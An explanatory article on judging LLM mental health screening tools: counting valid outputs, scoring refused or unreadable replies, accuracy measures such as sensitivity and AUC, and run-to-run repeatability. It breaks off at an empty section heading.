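# Judging whether an LLM mental health screening tool is fit for use: valid outputs, repeatability and clinical validation

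## What an LLM screening tool does and what has to be shown about it

Mental health screening identifies people who need further assessment. It usually relies on a short questionnaire in which a person rates a list of symptoms, and a total score at or above a fixed cut-off leads to further assessment. Researchers now test large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the same job. The model reads an interview transcript, a message or a written summary of questionnaire scores, and software turns its answer into an estimate of whether the person may have depression, anxiety or another condition.

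LLM screening tools are attractive because clinicians are in short supply. People in many European health systems can wait more than 60 days for a first psychiatric assessment (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*). A program can read a transcript at any hour, but that doesn't establish whether anyone should act on its output.

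### One case through the tool

*Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) describes a tool in enough detail to follow one person through it. The study used recordings of adults from the Los Angeles area sitting alone in a room and talking for 5 to 20 minutes with "Ellie", an animated interviewer on a screen. In an invented example, a participant tells Ellie that she wakes at four most nights and has stopped seeing friends.

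The patient's words must first be transcribed. For one of the two sets of interviews, the automatic transcripts supplied with the recordings contained so many errors that Lee and colleagues transcribed the audio again with Whisper, a speech-recognition model. Two researchers corrected the result by hand, and a third checked it. A clinic is unlikely to do that for every patient. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) replaced manual transcripts with automatic ones for interviews from the same collection, which changed 5% of screening decisions in the typical case and 37% in the worst. Even a perfect transcript omits tone of voice, pace of speech and facial expression, as *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening* acknowledges.

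The next step is the prompt, the text sent to the model. Lee and colleagues paste in the whole transcript and add one question, such as how much the participant expresses trouble falling or staying asleep. They ask for only a number from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Extremely"), and a setting cuts the answer off after one token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. The software repeats this with 22 other questions. Of the 23 questions, eight follow the symptoms on a standard depression questionnaire, five concern the person's language and ten concern habits of thought such as catastrophizing.

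The 23 numbers go into a linear regression, a weighted sum whose weights Lee and colleagues fitted on 140 participants with known questionnaire scores. The result is an estimate of the participant's own questionnaire score. If the estimate is 11 and the cut-off is 10, the tool flags her.

That flag gives less information than the estimated score behind it. Lee and colleagues' estimates were off by an average of 2.91 points on 46 people held back for testing, so someone with an estimate of 11 could easily have a true score of 8. Once the cut-off has turned the estimate into a flag, the person reading the result can't see that uncertainty.

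Other tools give a yes-or-no answer instead of a score. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) asked models for two or three sentences on whether a participant showed signs of depression, then a last line reading either "Prediction: Yes" or "Prediction: No". Their sample answer lists pride in work, family support and good coping, and ends with "Prediction: No". The software only has to find that last line. Without a score, however, there is no cut-off to adjust if the tool flags too many people or too few.

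People decide what happens after the screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Final Recommendation Statement* ties the benefit of depression screening to following up a positive result with further evaluation for diagnosis and, where appropriate, treatment or a referral. For the invented participant, a clinician would ask how long she has slept badly, what else is going on in her life, and whether she still manages at work.

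### The questionnaires, the interview, and why a flag is not a diagnosis

Several questionnaires recur in this research. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) asks how often each of nine symptoms of major depression has bothered a person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The PHQ-8 is the same form without the question on thoughts of self-harm, as *LongCounsel-8* (2026) explains. The Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS) has a separate subscale for each condition. *Personality characteristics, alexithymia and anxiety/depression in breast cancer patients undergoing radiotherapy* describes it as a way to find probable cases, not to diagnose them. The Zung Self-Rating Depression Scale (SDS) has 20 items. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses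 it with the cut-off common in Chinese studies.

In the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), a trained clinician works through the criteria in the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, with the person being assessed. The clinician follows set modules but uses clinical judgement.

| Instrument | Who completes it | Content | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | The person | 9 items, total 0–27 | 10 |
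| PHQ-8 | The person | 8 items, total 0–24 | 10 |
| HADS | The person | 7 items on anxiety, 7 on depression, 0–21 each | 8 on either half |
| Zung SDS | The person | 20 items, converted to a standard score | 53 (Yang and colleagues) |
| SCID | A trained clinician | Diagnostic modules | None: the clinician decides whether the criteria are met |

In medicine, screening has a fairly strict meaning. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) describes it as giving a questionnaire with a preset cut-off to people not yet identified as possibly depressed, then assessing those who score positive to see whether they meet the criteria. Without that assessment, the questionnaire only produces a list of people who scored positive.

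Even with a good questionnaire, a flag is far from a diagnosis. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) points out that a diagnosis requires understanding how long a disturbance has lasted, in what context, and how it affects daily life. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) reports a telephone survey of 198,678 US adults, of whom 17,040 scored 10 or more. About half of these (49.7%) had major depressive disorder, 23.9% had another depressive disorder, and most of the rest had low mood or loss of interest without a disorder. These figures probably overstate how well the questionnaire works, because the survey based its diagnoses on a second way of counting the same PHQ-8 answers, not on interviews by clinicians.

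Every accuracy figure in an LLM study depends on the reference standard, the independent judgement with which researchers compare the tool. Lin compared a model with the PHQ-8, as did Lee and colleagues, so a perfect result in either study would mean that the tool reproduces people's answers on a questionnaire. Zhu and colleagues compared theirs with SCID diagnoses that clinicians with master's degrees made for 555 people. Those diagnoses are harder to match and closer to what clinicians want to know.

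### Reading the accuracy figures

In an invented benchmark of 200 recorded interviews, half are with people who have depression according to a SCID. The tool flags 85 of the 100 people with depression and clears 85 of the 100 without it.

| Invented example | Depression | No depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

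Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags: 85 / (85 + 15) = 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag: 85 / (85 + 15) = 85%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It is calculated along the top row instead of down a column: 85 / (85 + 15) = 85%.

The three figures match only because the example is symmetrical. Positive predictive value falls when a smaller share of the people screened have depression, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and few clinics see equal numbers of patients with and without depression.

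Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the least trustworthy measure of a screening tool. The best model of Zhu and colleagues reached 86% accuracy for depression, but only 81 of their 555 participants had depression. A program that answered "No" for everyone would have missed every case and still been right for 474 of the 555 participants, or 85%.

Negeri and colleagues pooled data from 100 studies with 44,503 participants and found that the PHQ-9, at the cut-off of 10, had a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% each when the reference standard was a clinician's interview such as the SCID. Against fully structured interviews, which lay interviewers read out without exercising clinical judgement, sensitivity was lower by a median of 21 percentage points across cut-offs. So the choice of reference standard alone can change a tool's reported sensitivity by more than most of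 the differences between competing tools.

The choice of cut-off can also change a questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* covers 676 patients with chronic illnesses in South African primary care, each of whom also had a structured clinical interview (SCID). At a cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 had a specificity of 96.5% but a sensitivity of only 41.6%, so it missed more than half of the people with depression. Lowering the cut-off to 5 on the same questionnaire raised sensitivity to 80.5% and reduced specificity to 71.8%.

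Researchers often avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose three people with depression score 14, 11 and 8, and three without it score 9, 6 and 4 (invented numbers). There are nine ways to pair a person with depression and a person without it, and the person with depression scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a cut-off of 10, the tool flags two of the three people with depression and nobody else.

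Adding five points to every score does not change the order of the six people, so the AUC is still 0.89. But the tool now flags all three people with depression and two of the three without. The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, so a clinic can't tell from it how many people the tool will flag.

### The intended-use statement

No one can judge whether 85% sensitivity is good enough until someone has written down what the tool is for. An intended-use statement sets out who gets screened, where, who reads the flag and what that reader does with it. It should also name the people and purposes it excludes.

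Existing screening policy offers a model. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* concerns adults of 19 or older without symptoms, on evidence relevant to primary care, and a summary for clinicians from the US Preventive Services Task Force leaves out people who already have a diagnosed mental health disorder. For an LLM tool, an invented statement might run:

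Adults aged 19 or older with no diagnosed mental health disorder talk to an automated interviewer for ten minutes before a routine primary care appointment. The practice nurse sees the result the same day. Flagged patients get a diagnostic interview within two weeks, and unflagged patients receive ordinary care. If the tool gives no usable answer, the nurse hands the patient a PHQ-9. The practice does not use the tool to assess suicide risk.

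Each sentence of it makes some check possible. A tool that fails on 3% of patients is a nuisance if the nurse has a paper form ready, but a safety problem if the software records those patients as "not flagged" without alerting anyone. Offering an interview within two weeks requires enough capacity, so the number of false alarms matters as much as the number of cases found. A missed case does less harm if the patient still sees a doctor that morning than if the tool decides who gets an appointment. Morales Gil and colleagues suggest that people should review the positive and uncertain results, which is sensible but would not help a person with depression whom the tool had confidently cleared.

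Suicide risk is excluded for two reasons. The Task Force found too little evidence to judge the benefits and harms of screening adults for it, even with established methods, and a tool built to reproduce the PHQ-8 would not cover it because the PHQ-8 has no self-harm item.

Yang and colleagues make their study easier to judge by stating its purpose plainly. Their models predicted whether university students would reach the cut-off on the 20-item SDS from their answers to 126 items on other questionnaires. Asking 126 questions to predict the result of 20 would save no labour, and they write that this was not the aim. They call the study an offline benchmark on data the university had already collected, and it should be judged as one. In *The MADRS Pipeline*, Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for clinical trials, where trained clinicians already rate each patient on a ten-item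 depression scale. The tool estimates severity from recorded interviews and flags clinicians' ratings that look problematic. Its steps resemble those of a screening tool, but the patients are already in a depression trial, so its strong correlation with expert ratings (0.867) is little evidence of how well it would find unrecognised depression in a waiting room.

### Five questions, in order

With the purpose settled, the evidence for a tool has to answer five questions:

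1. Does it answer? The software must be able to read a score or label from the model's output.
2. Does it repeat itself? The same case, submitted again, should lead to the same decision.
3. Does its answer survive a change of setup? The setup, or configuration, is everything that fixes how the tool answers, from the model and its version to the prompt, the transcription and the cut-off.
4. Is the evidence large enough? The number of people with and without the condition limits how precisely anyone can know sensitivity and specificity.
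5. Does it work in patients? That takes people enrolled as they arrive, under a plan fixed beforehand.

The first three take little work to check, since comparing two runs of a tool doesn't require a diagnosis. They also come first because, if a tool changes its decision from one run to the next, a sensitivity of 85% describes only the run it was measured on.

A good result on one question does not guarantee a good result on the next, as studies from 2026 show. When Lee and colleagues asked their model to rate how self-focused a participant's language was, it produced a valid number, but that number was 8 for 137 of 140 people, which made the ratings useless for telling people apart. In the study by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, with two worked examples in its prompt, ranked first among twelve combinations of model and prompt on the main accuracy measure. But when they submitted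 each of 2,258 students' data ten times, it gave conflicting or unusable answers for 23.6% of the students, compared with 1.5% for a Gemini model with almost the same accuracy.

A repeatable tool can also give different results when its setup changes. Lin's method used the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible answer, which removes nearly all chance variation, and re-running one set of prompts changed 1 decision in 500. But reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed a median of 20% of decisions, even though the interviews and symptom questions stayed the same.

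A tool can also give similar results when its prompt is reworded and still have little evidence behind it. When Lee and colleagues had an LLM rewrite their prompt, the average error rose only from 2.91 to 3.22 points. That is reassuring, but the result comes from only 46 people. In a hypothetical test set where 14 people have depression, each one the tool misses lowers its sensitivity by about seven percentage points.

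A large sample does not settle the last question either. Yang and colleagues had 6,395 students, all from one university and all with questionnaires already on file, and they state that their results establish neither external validity nor diagnostic usefulness. Reviews can be more favourable. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* puts such models on a par with the PHQ-9 at its usual cut-off, while calling for a better understanding of how they perform in real-world settings. Morales Gil and colleagues give LLMs a sensitivity of 0.84 to 0.93 for depression and anxiety, but only one of the five studies in their sensitivity chart concerns depression. The others deal with cognitive impairment, schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress after childbirth. They also judged the diagnostic accuracy studies to have a moderate risk of bias in participant selection,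 which is where a benchmark is most likely to differ from patients in a clinic.

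## Counting how often the tool gives a usable answer

In the invented benchmark of 200 interviews, the tool either flagged or cleared every person. Real tools sometimes do neither, because the software finds nothing in the model's reply that it can turn into a score or a label. A reply counts as a valid output if the software can read the planned score or label from it under rules that the developers fixed in advance. The basic measure is then a simple fraction:

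valid-output rate = valid outputs / all cases submitted

Researchers can easily use the wrong denominator. If a team submits 200 interviews, discards 12 unreadable replies and then describes a study of 188 participants, its valid-output rate is 94%, but readers can't work that out from the paper.

### How an answer fails

Suppose a tool asks for a whole number from 0 to 10 on each of eight symptoms. Its replies can fail in at least these ways (the examples are invented):

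| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't assess anyone's mental health. Please see a professional." |
| Safety filter | The provider blocks the transcript and sends back an empty reply |
| Broken format | The scores run together without the separator the software expects |
| Missing item | Scores for seven of the eight symptoms |
| Number outside the scale | "12" |
| Conflicting answers | "Probably 3, though 7 would also be defensible" |
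| Truncated reply | An explanation hits the length limit before it reaches a score |
| Interface error | The connection drops and no reply arrives |

Logging the reason for each failure is useful because the remedies differ. The software can retry after a dropped connection, which is unrelated to the patient, but a refusal may depend heavily on what the patient said.

Missing items are a particular problem for tools that ask many questions. The tool of Lee and colleagues needs 23 ratings per participant. If each rating were valid 99.5% of the time (an invented figure) and failures occurred at random, all 23 would be valid for only 0.995^23, or 89%, of participants. A clinic will notice the rate per person, which is much lower than the rate per question.

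### Reading, repairing and asking again

Developers have to decide how the software will read replies before they see any results. Hanafi, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses*, tested 33 models, mostly on social media posts labelled for depression, stress or suicide risk. For yes-or-no questions, their software searched each reply for "yes" and "no" and treated a reply with both words, or neither, as invalid. Long replies failed more often because explanations tend to use both words, so the team capped replies at two tokens. The cap works only when a reply starts with the answer, because everything after the second token is cut off.

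A rule can also produce a valid output that is wrong. Yang and colleagues asked for a probability and allowed for models that answered in percentages by dividing any number above 1 and up to 100 by 100. Under that rule, a bare "2" becomes 2%, but a bare "1" is read as 100%. Such replies may never have turned up, but anyone who settles a question like this after the results are in can see which reading makes the tool look better.

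Many providers let developers require a reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. Yang and colleagues did this, with separate fields for a label, a probability and the evidence. The requirement controls only the form of the reply, so valid JSON can still contain a probability of 140, or the label "negative" next to a probability of 0.8. Yang and colleagues handled contradictions between the two fields by ignoring the label and basing every decision on the probability.

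When the format breaks, software can often repair it. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in conversations about mental health and used three of them to grade all the replies. If a grading model returned broken JSON that already contained its verdict, the software extracted the verdict instead of asking again, which kept the original judgement.

Asking the model again is riskier. *RACER* (Singh, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that used GPT-4 to analyse interviews with 93 health workers and trainees about the COVID-19 crisis. The system sorted answers into themes and did not screen anyone, but it had the same problem with output. GPT-4 filled in a table of about 40 questions for each transcript, and the software rejected tables with missing rows or a broken layout. About 5% to 6% of transcripts failed at the first attempt. In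 a harder step, GPT-4 sorted everyone's answers to one question into themes. Almost 20 of the 40 questions failed at first, and the system needed nearly 80% more calls than planned.

The software called GPT-4 again until it got a valid reply, so the valid-output rate after retries had to be 100%. The number of calls is more informative. Four or five transcripts failed at first, but the team made roughly nine extra calls (about 10%). If the failures had been random, one retry each would nearly always have been enough. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but they are consistent with certain transcripts failing repeatedly.

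Retrying until the model gives a valid answer also changes what the study measures. If a model refuses a transcript three times and answers on the fourth attempt, counting only the fourth answer measures a tool that no clinic will have unless it also retries three times. Flathers and colleagues sensibly repeated requests after connection failures but recorded a refusal as the model's answer, because retrying until the model complied would misrepresent how it behaves in use.

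A study should report the rate of valid outputs at the first attempt and the rate after repair and any retries. For example, in a hypothetical study of 200 interviews, the tool might give a valid output for 180 (90%) at the first attempt and 188 (94%) after repair, with no retries after refusals. A clinic could then expect about 6% of patients to end up without a result. The difference between the two rates shows how much the tool depends on its repair code, and the first-attempt rate is likely to change first when the provider changes the model.

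### Twelve setups and 6,395 students

Yang and colleagues counted invalid outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, testing each with four prompts. Their software turned each student's sex, age and questionnaire scores into a short written profile, and the model had to return the probability that the student would reach the depression cut-off.

Prompt A stated the task and output format and banned diagnostic wording. Prompt B added the cut-off of 53 and told the model to keep its probability consistent with its label. Prompt E1 added two worked examples, one from a student above the cut-off and one from a student below it, and E2 had four. All the examples came from first-year students. The main comparison used 2,186 second-year students, 534 of whom had reached the cut-off.

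Yang and colleagues counted an output as valid if the provider returned a reply, the software could read it as JSON or repair it into JSON, and it contained a probability between 0 and 1 after conversion. They state clearly that the validity rates include repaired outputs, so the rates don't measure how often the models produced clean JSON unaided.

Across all four prompts, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 together produced one invalid output in 17,488. The Gemini model produced 220 in 8,744, and the prompt made a large difference.

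| Gemini 3 Flash preview | Invalid outputs (of 2,186) | AUC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 27 (1.24%) | 0.814 | 0.555 |
| Prompt B | 140 (6.40%) | 0.818 | 0.514 |
| Prompt E1 | 49 (2.24%) | 0.839 | 0.679 |
| Prompt E2 | 4 (0.18%) | 0.834 | 0.730 |

Macro-F1 is a way of scoring decisions that does not let the larger group dominate. For one group, say the people with the condition, F1 combines the correct decisions with both kinds of error:

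F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The same formula with the two groups swapped gives an F1 for the people without the condition, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The program that answers "No" for every participant in the study by Zhu and colleagues is right 85% of the time, but its F1 is 0 for the people with depression and 948/1029, or 0.92, for the others, so its macro-F1 is only 0.46.

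With prompt B, Gemini had a respectable AUC but a macro-F1 close to that of a program that never flags anyone. The 140 invalid outputs explain only part of this gap. The AUC covers the 2,046 students with a valid probability and uses no cut-off, while macro-F1 covers all 2,186, counts each invalid output as a wrong decision, and depends on a cut-off of 0.5. Counting 140 outputs as errors can lower accuracy by at most 6.4 percentage points, and prompt A, with only 27 invalid outputs, had a macro-F1 of 0.555, which is hardly better.

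Most of the gap probably comes from probabilities that were too high. With prompt B, Gemini's probabilities differed from the observed share of students above the cut-off by an average of 0.354. Only about a quarter of students were above the cut-off, so probabilities that were too low could not alone have produced a difference that large. Many students must have received a probability far above their real risk, which means many false alarms at a probability threshold of 0.5.

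### When a better prompt is only a more readable one

Invalid outputs can also distort comparisons between prompts, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses in Arabic* (Zahran, Fouda and colleagues, 2025) shows. The study tested eight models on Arabic social media posts, using two prompts with the same content. One prompt asked the model to act as a psychologist. The other dropped that line and set out the task and guidelines under headings. When the models had to choose among several conditions, the structured prompt raised balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged across categories, by 14.5 points.

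When Zahran and colleagues compared only the posts that had drawn a readable answer under both prompts, the less structured prompt was ahead by 1.6 points. The structured prompt had scored higher overall because the models followed its instructions about format. It is still the better choice for a clinic, since an unreadable answer is useless, but its higher score doesn't show that headings help a model recognise depression.

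On yes-or-no questions, the two prompts differed by less than a point and most models gave valid answers to both, which is a reason to keep a screening tool's output simple. Adding worked examples to the structured prompt also helped, leaving only one combination of model and dataset with more than 10% invalid replies, at 16%. The fall from 6.40% to 0.18% in the student study is further evidence that examples help, but Yang and colleagues note that their examples also showed the output format, so the effect of the format can't be separated from that of the examples' content.

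The 2024 results concern models that are now old, but they show that a larger or newer model does not guarantee valid output. Hanafi and colleagues found invalid rates from 0% to 33.5%. Mistral Large failed on 19.68% of requests and its successor on none, but GPT-4 failed on 0.02% and the later GPT-4 Turbo on 1.64%. Small changes in wording also mattered. Llama 3 8b gave 57 invalid replies per 1,000 posts with one version of a severity prompt and 7 with the next, which differed only in repeating the instruction to answer without explanation. A valid-output rate therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and it needs measuring again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

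### Scoring the people without an answer

Suppose 12 of the 200 interviews in the invented benchmark still have no usable answer after repair, and 10 of those 12 come from people with depression. The results table now needs a third row for these 12 interviews.

| Invented example | Depression | No depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77 | 15 | 92 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 83 | 96 |
| No usable answer | 10 | 2 | 12 |
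| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The valid-output rate is 94% overall, but 90% among people with depression and 98% among the rest. Sensitivity and specificity depend on what the researchers do with the third row:

| What happens to the 12 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers drop them | 77/90 = 85.6% | 83/98 = 84.7% |
| Researchers count them all as errors | 77/100 = 77% | 83/100 = 83% |
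| Software records them as "not flagged" | 77/100 = 77% | 85/100 = 85% |
| The nurse gives them a PHQ-9, which finds 8 of the 10 and clears the other 2 | 85/100 = 85% | 85/100 = 85% |

Dropping the failures gives almost exactly the 85% of the original example, which hides the failures. That figure measures only how good the tool's decisions are when it makes them. A clinic wants to know how many of its patients with depression the tool will find, which is 77 in 100. Recording failures as "not flagged" is worse still, because the software passes over 10 people with depression without telling anyone, and the two failures among people without depression count as successes.

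Medical researchers faced the problem of unusable results long before LLMs, because some scans are too poor to read. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, pooled 26 studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries. When they included the unreadable scans, sensitivity fell from 98.2% to 92.7% and the AUC from 0.99 to 0.93.

The "intention to diagnose" approach counts everyone the researchers set out to test. An unreadable result counts as a miss if the person has the disease and as a false alarm if not (*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). The second row of the table above uses this rule, as did Yang and colleagues when they scored decisions. The rule is deliberately harsh, and *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, which also applies it, calls it a worst-case scenario.

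It may be too harsh. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* re-analysed the same 26 studies with a statistical model that treats the unreadable scans as missing data. Its estimates were close to those obtained by dropping the scans. How far to trust them depends on whether the patients with unreadable scans were much like the others. For a screening tool, that similarity is in doubt when 10 of 12 failures come from people with depression.

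Publishing the whole three-row table is safer because readers can then work out the range for themselves. In the invented example, the tool gave no usable answer for 10 people with depression. Sensitivity is 77% if it would have missed all of them and 87% if it would have found them all. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) looked at reviews covering 1,156 studies of medical tests and found that only 35% had adequately reported their inconclusive results.

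Shinkins and colleagues also distinguish invalid results from valid but inconclusive ones, which researchers often group together. An invalid result, such as a blurred scan or a truncated reply, can't be interpreted. A valid but inconclusive result is a proper reading that points neither way, such as a model's answer that the transcript is unclear. They would put only the inconclusive results in the main table and report invalid results separately, split by whether the person has the disease. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a later review of methods, repeats this advice. Splitting the results by disease status matters more than the table's layout, because without the split nobody could see that 10 of the 12 failures had depression.

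The distinction matters for LLM tools because a developer can eliminate inconclusive answers with one line in the prompt. Hanafi et al. and Zahran et al. both prompted the model to pick the most probable label if a post was unclear. This keeps the valid-output rate high but hides the model's uncertainty from anyone reading the result.

If a tool may answer "unclear", researchers should score that answer according to what happens to the patient next. Shinkins and colleagues illustrate this with CT scans for bladder cancer, 15% of which were inconclusive. The positive predictive value was 99% when those scans were excluded. But patients with an inconclusive scan would have needed a further examination, just like patients with a positive one, and counting the inconclusive scans as positive lowered the figure to 58%.

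The same logic supports sending failures to a person, as in the last row of the table. The 85% there is a fair figure for the practice as a whole, provided that the study actually included handing out the questionnaires and counting the results. It measures the tool, the nurse and the PHQ-9 together, so if the software fails to alert the nurse, the figure drops back to 77%.

### Whether failures fall on the most unwell patients

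The tool will probably fail more often for people with severe depression. They are more likely to talk about suicide or abuse, which can trigger safety filters, and some will speak very little, or too quietly for a clean transcript. Similarly, in studies of ankle injuries, pain or swelling sometimes made an examination impossible. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury* counted those patients as injured, because a clinician would suspect an injury.

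There is little direct evidence for LLM screening, and most of it is from 2024. Hanafi and colleagues reported that the interface for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro blocked prompts that mentioned sexual abuse or grooming, so they left later Gemini models out of their tests. They also suspected that safety training explained why Llama 3.1 405b failed on 9.0% of requests, compared with 0.37% for the older Llama 3 70b. Their invalid rates can't confirm this because they combine refusals with every other kind of unreadable reply.

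In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 405b had to tell posts about suicidal thoughts from posts about depression, where guessing would be right about half the time. With one of the structured prompts, its accuracy was 2.2%. Poor judgement doesn't produce a score that low, but mostly declining to answer does, if each missing answer counts as an error. On posts about stress, the same prompt gave 58.8%. Refusal isn't the only possible cause of very low scores, though. Gemma 2b, a very small model that often ignored instructions, scored 5% on the same posts with another prompt.

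Newer models seem to refuse less. Flathers and colleagues gave 20 models 610 conversations about mental health, and only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused 10, mostly ones about psychiatric medication or requests in a clinician's voice, and Claude Fable 5 refused 3, about conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. But these results can't be used as a refusal rate for screening, because the conversations were synthetic, only 19 were mainly about suicide or self-harm, and the models had to reply helpfully, not rate anyone.

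In an earlier step of the same study, which was closer to screening, Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 5,000 health conversations by whether they concerned mental health. It repeatedly refused to classify one of them, a question about anthrax. Flathers and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat refusals as borderline cases, so the question went to human reviewers.

The student study doesn't answer this question either, because its models received only scores. A model that never fails on a list of numbers may still fail on a transcript in which someone describes a suicide plan. Developers can test this by submitting transcripts with such passages and counting the failures separately. They should do so even if, like the invented practice, they exclude suicide risk from the tool's purpose, because patients will still mention it. If a filter blocks a patient's transcript of this kind, a clinician should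 read it the same day.

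## Measuring whether the tool repeats its own answer

A tool that returns a valid output for every patient can still flag a patient on one run and clear them on the next, given the same transcript and prompt. This variation between runs of one configuration is called run-to-run variance. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for late-life depression*, point out that many evaluations ask a model each question only once, although a user gets a single reply and can't know whether the next one would differ.

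### Where the variation comes from

At each step of writing an answer, an LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a score, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw lands on something other than the likeliest token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the formula, in which z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

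P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Suppose a tool must answer "Yes" or "No", and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "Yes" a 60% probability for a certain patient (an invented figure). At 0.7 the probability of "Yes" is 64%, and at 0.1 it is 98%. At 0 the software takes the more likely token, so the answer is "Yes" every time. The patient is just as borderline as before, but the output no longer shows it. Lin's method keeps that information because it reads the probabilities instead of drawing an answer.

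Models hosted on a provider's servers often give different answers to the same input even at a temperature of 0, which in principle should make a tool repeat itself exactly. A common explanation is that thousands of parallel calculations finish in a random order and round differently each time. The order of additions can change a result because computers store only a limited number of digits. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

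Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows why that explanation is incomplete. A server that processes exactly the same group of requests twice gets the same results. But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which numbers are added. A patient's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. When the lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, it got 80 different replies. After it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical.

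Providers add further variation by sending successive requests to different processors, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. The paper recorded GPT-4.1's token probabilities fluctuating over two weeks in response to the single letter "x". Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, doesn't remove any of this variation because it makes the draws repeatable but doesn't change the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

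These rounding differences are tiny and change nothing for most patients. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several processors, models and batch sizes and found a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8, so they matter when the model is already close to undecided. When Lin re-ran the same prompts in different batches on a single workstation, the estimated PHQ-8 totals changed by a median of 0.003 points and at most 0.68. Developers who run their own model can remove the differences if they accept slower answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the average slowdown at about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running LLMs.

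Tools that write an explanation before giving a score are more likely to produce different scores across repeated runs than tools that answer with one number. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different word early in the explanation can lead to a different score.

### Setting up the repeat test

A repeat test submits the same stored cases to the tool again, unchanged. Interviewing the same people again doesn't isolate the tool's repeatability, because their mood and their words may have changed. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, 122 people described their mental state twice, two weeks apart. Depression scores computed from their words correlated at 0.66 to 0.75 between the two occasions, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for ordinary depression questionnaires. Those correlations reflect both changes in the people and noise in the method.

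Xiao and colleagues' procedure is worth copying, although they tested chatbots' advice, not screening. Before testing began, they randomly drew 30 of their 90 questions, ten from each of three levels of clinical risk. They asked three chatbots these questions in early July 2026 and again about ten days later, each time in a new conversation and a new random order, with memory switched off where the service allowed it. They recorded the model name and date of each session. Psychiatrists rated the replies without knowing which round they came from.

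Each repeat of the test needs a new conversation. If the chatbot can see its earlier answer, it may copy it, which would make the tool look more consistent than it is.

The test cases should resemble the people the tool will screen, because the choice of cases also affects the result. Yang and colleagues first repeated 120 cases, half of them students above the depression cut-off, and GPT-5.4 mini gave inconsistent results for 38 (32%). In a full year group of 2,258 students, 28% of whom were above the cut-off, it gave inconsistent results for 23.6%. Part of the gap may be chance, but students above the cut-off also got inconsistent results more often (30.6%) than the others (20.8%), so a sample with too many of them will overstate the inconsistency. Researchers should also test difficult transcripts, but report those results separately.

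The timing of repeat runs matters because the provider's servers and software change. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, ran each of their configurations five times in a row, which took one to two hours. This measures short-term variation, but a clinic will use the tool for months. A sensible plan is to run the tool several times on one day and several more times some weeks later, recording the exact model version, provider, settings, dates and retries.

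### Two runs, five runs, ten runs

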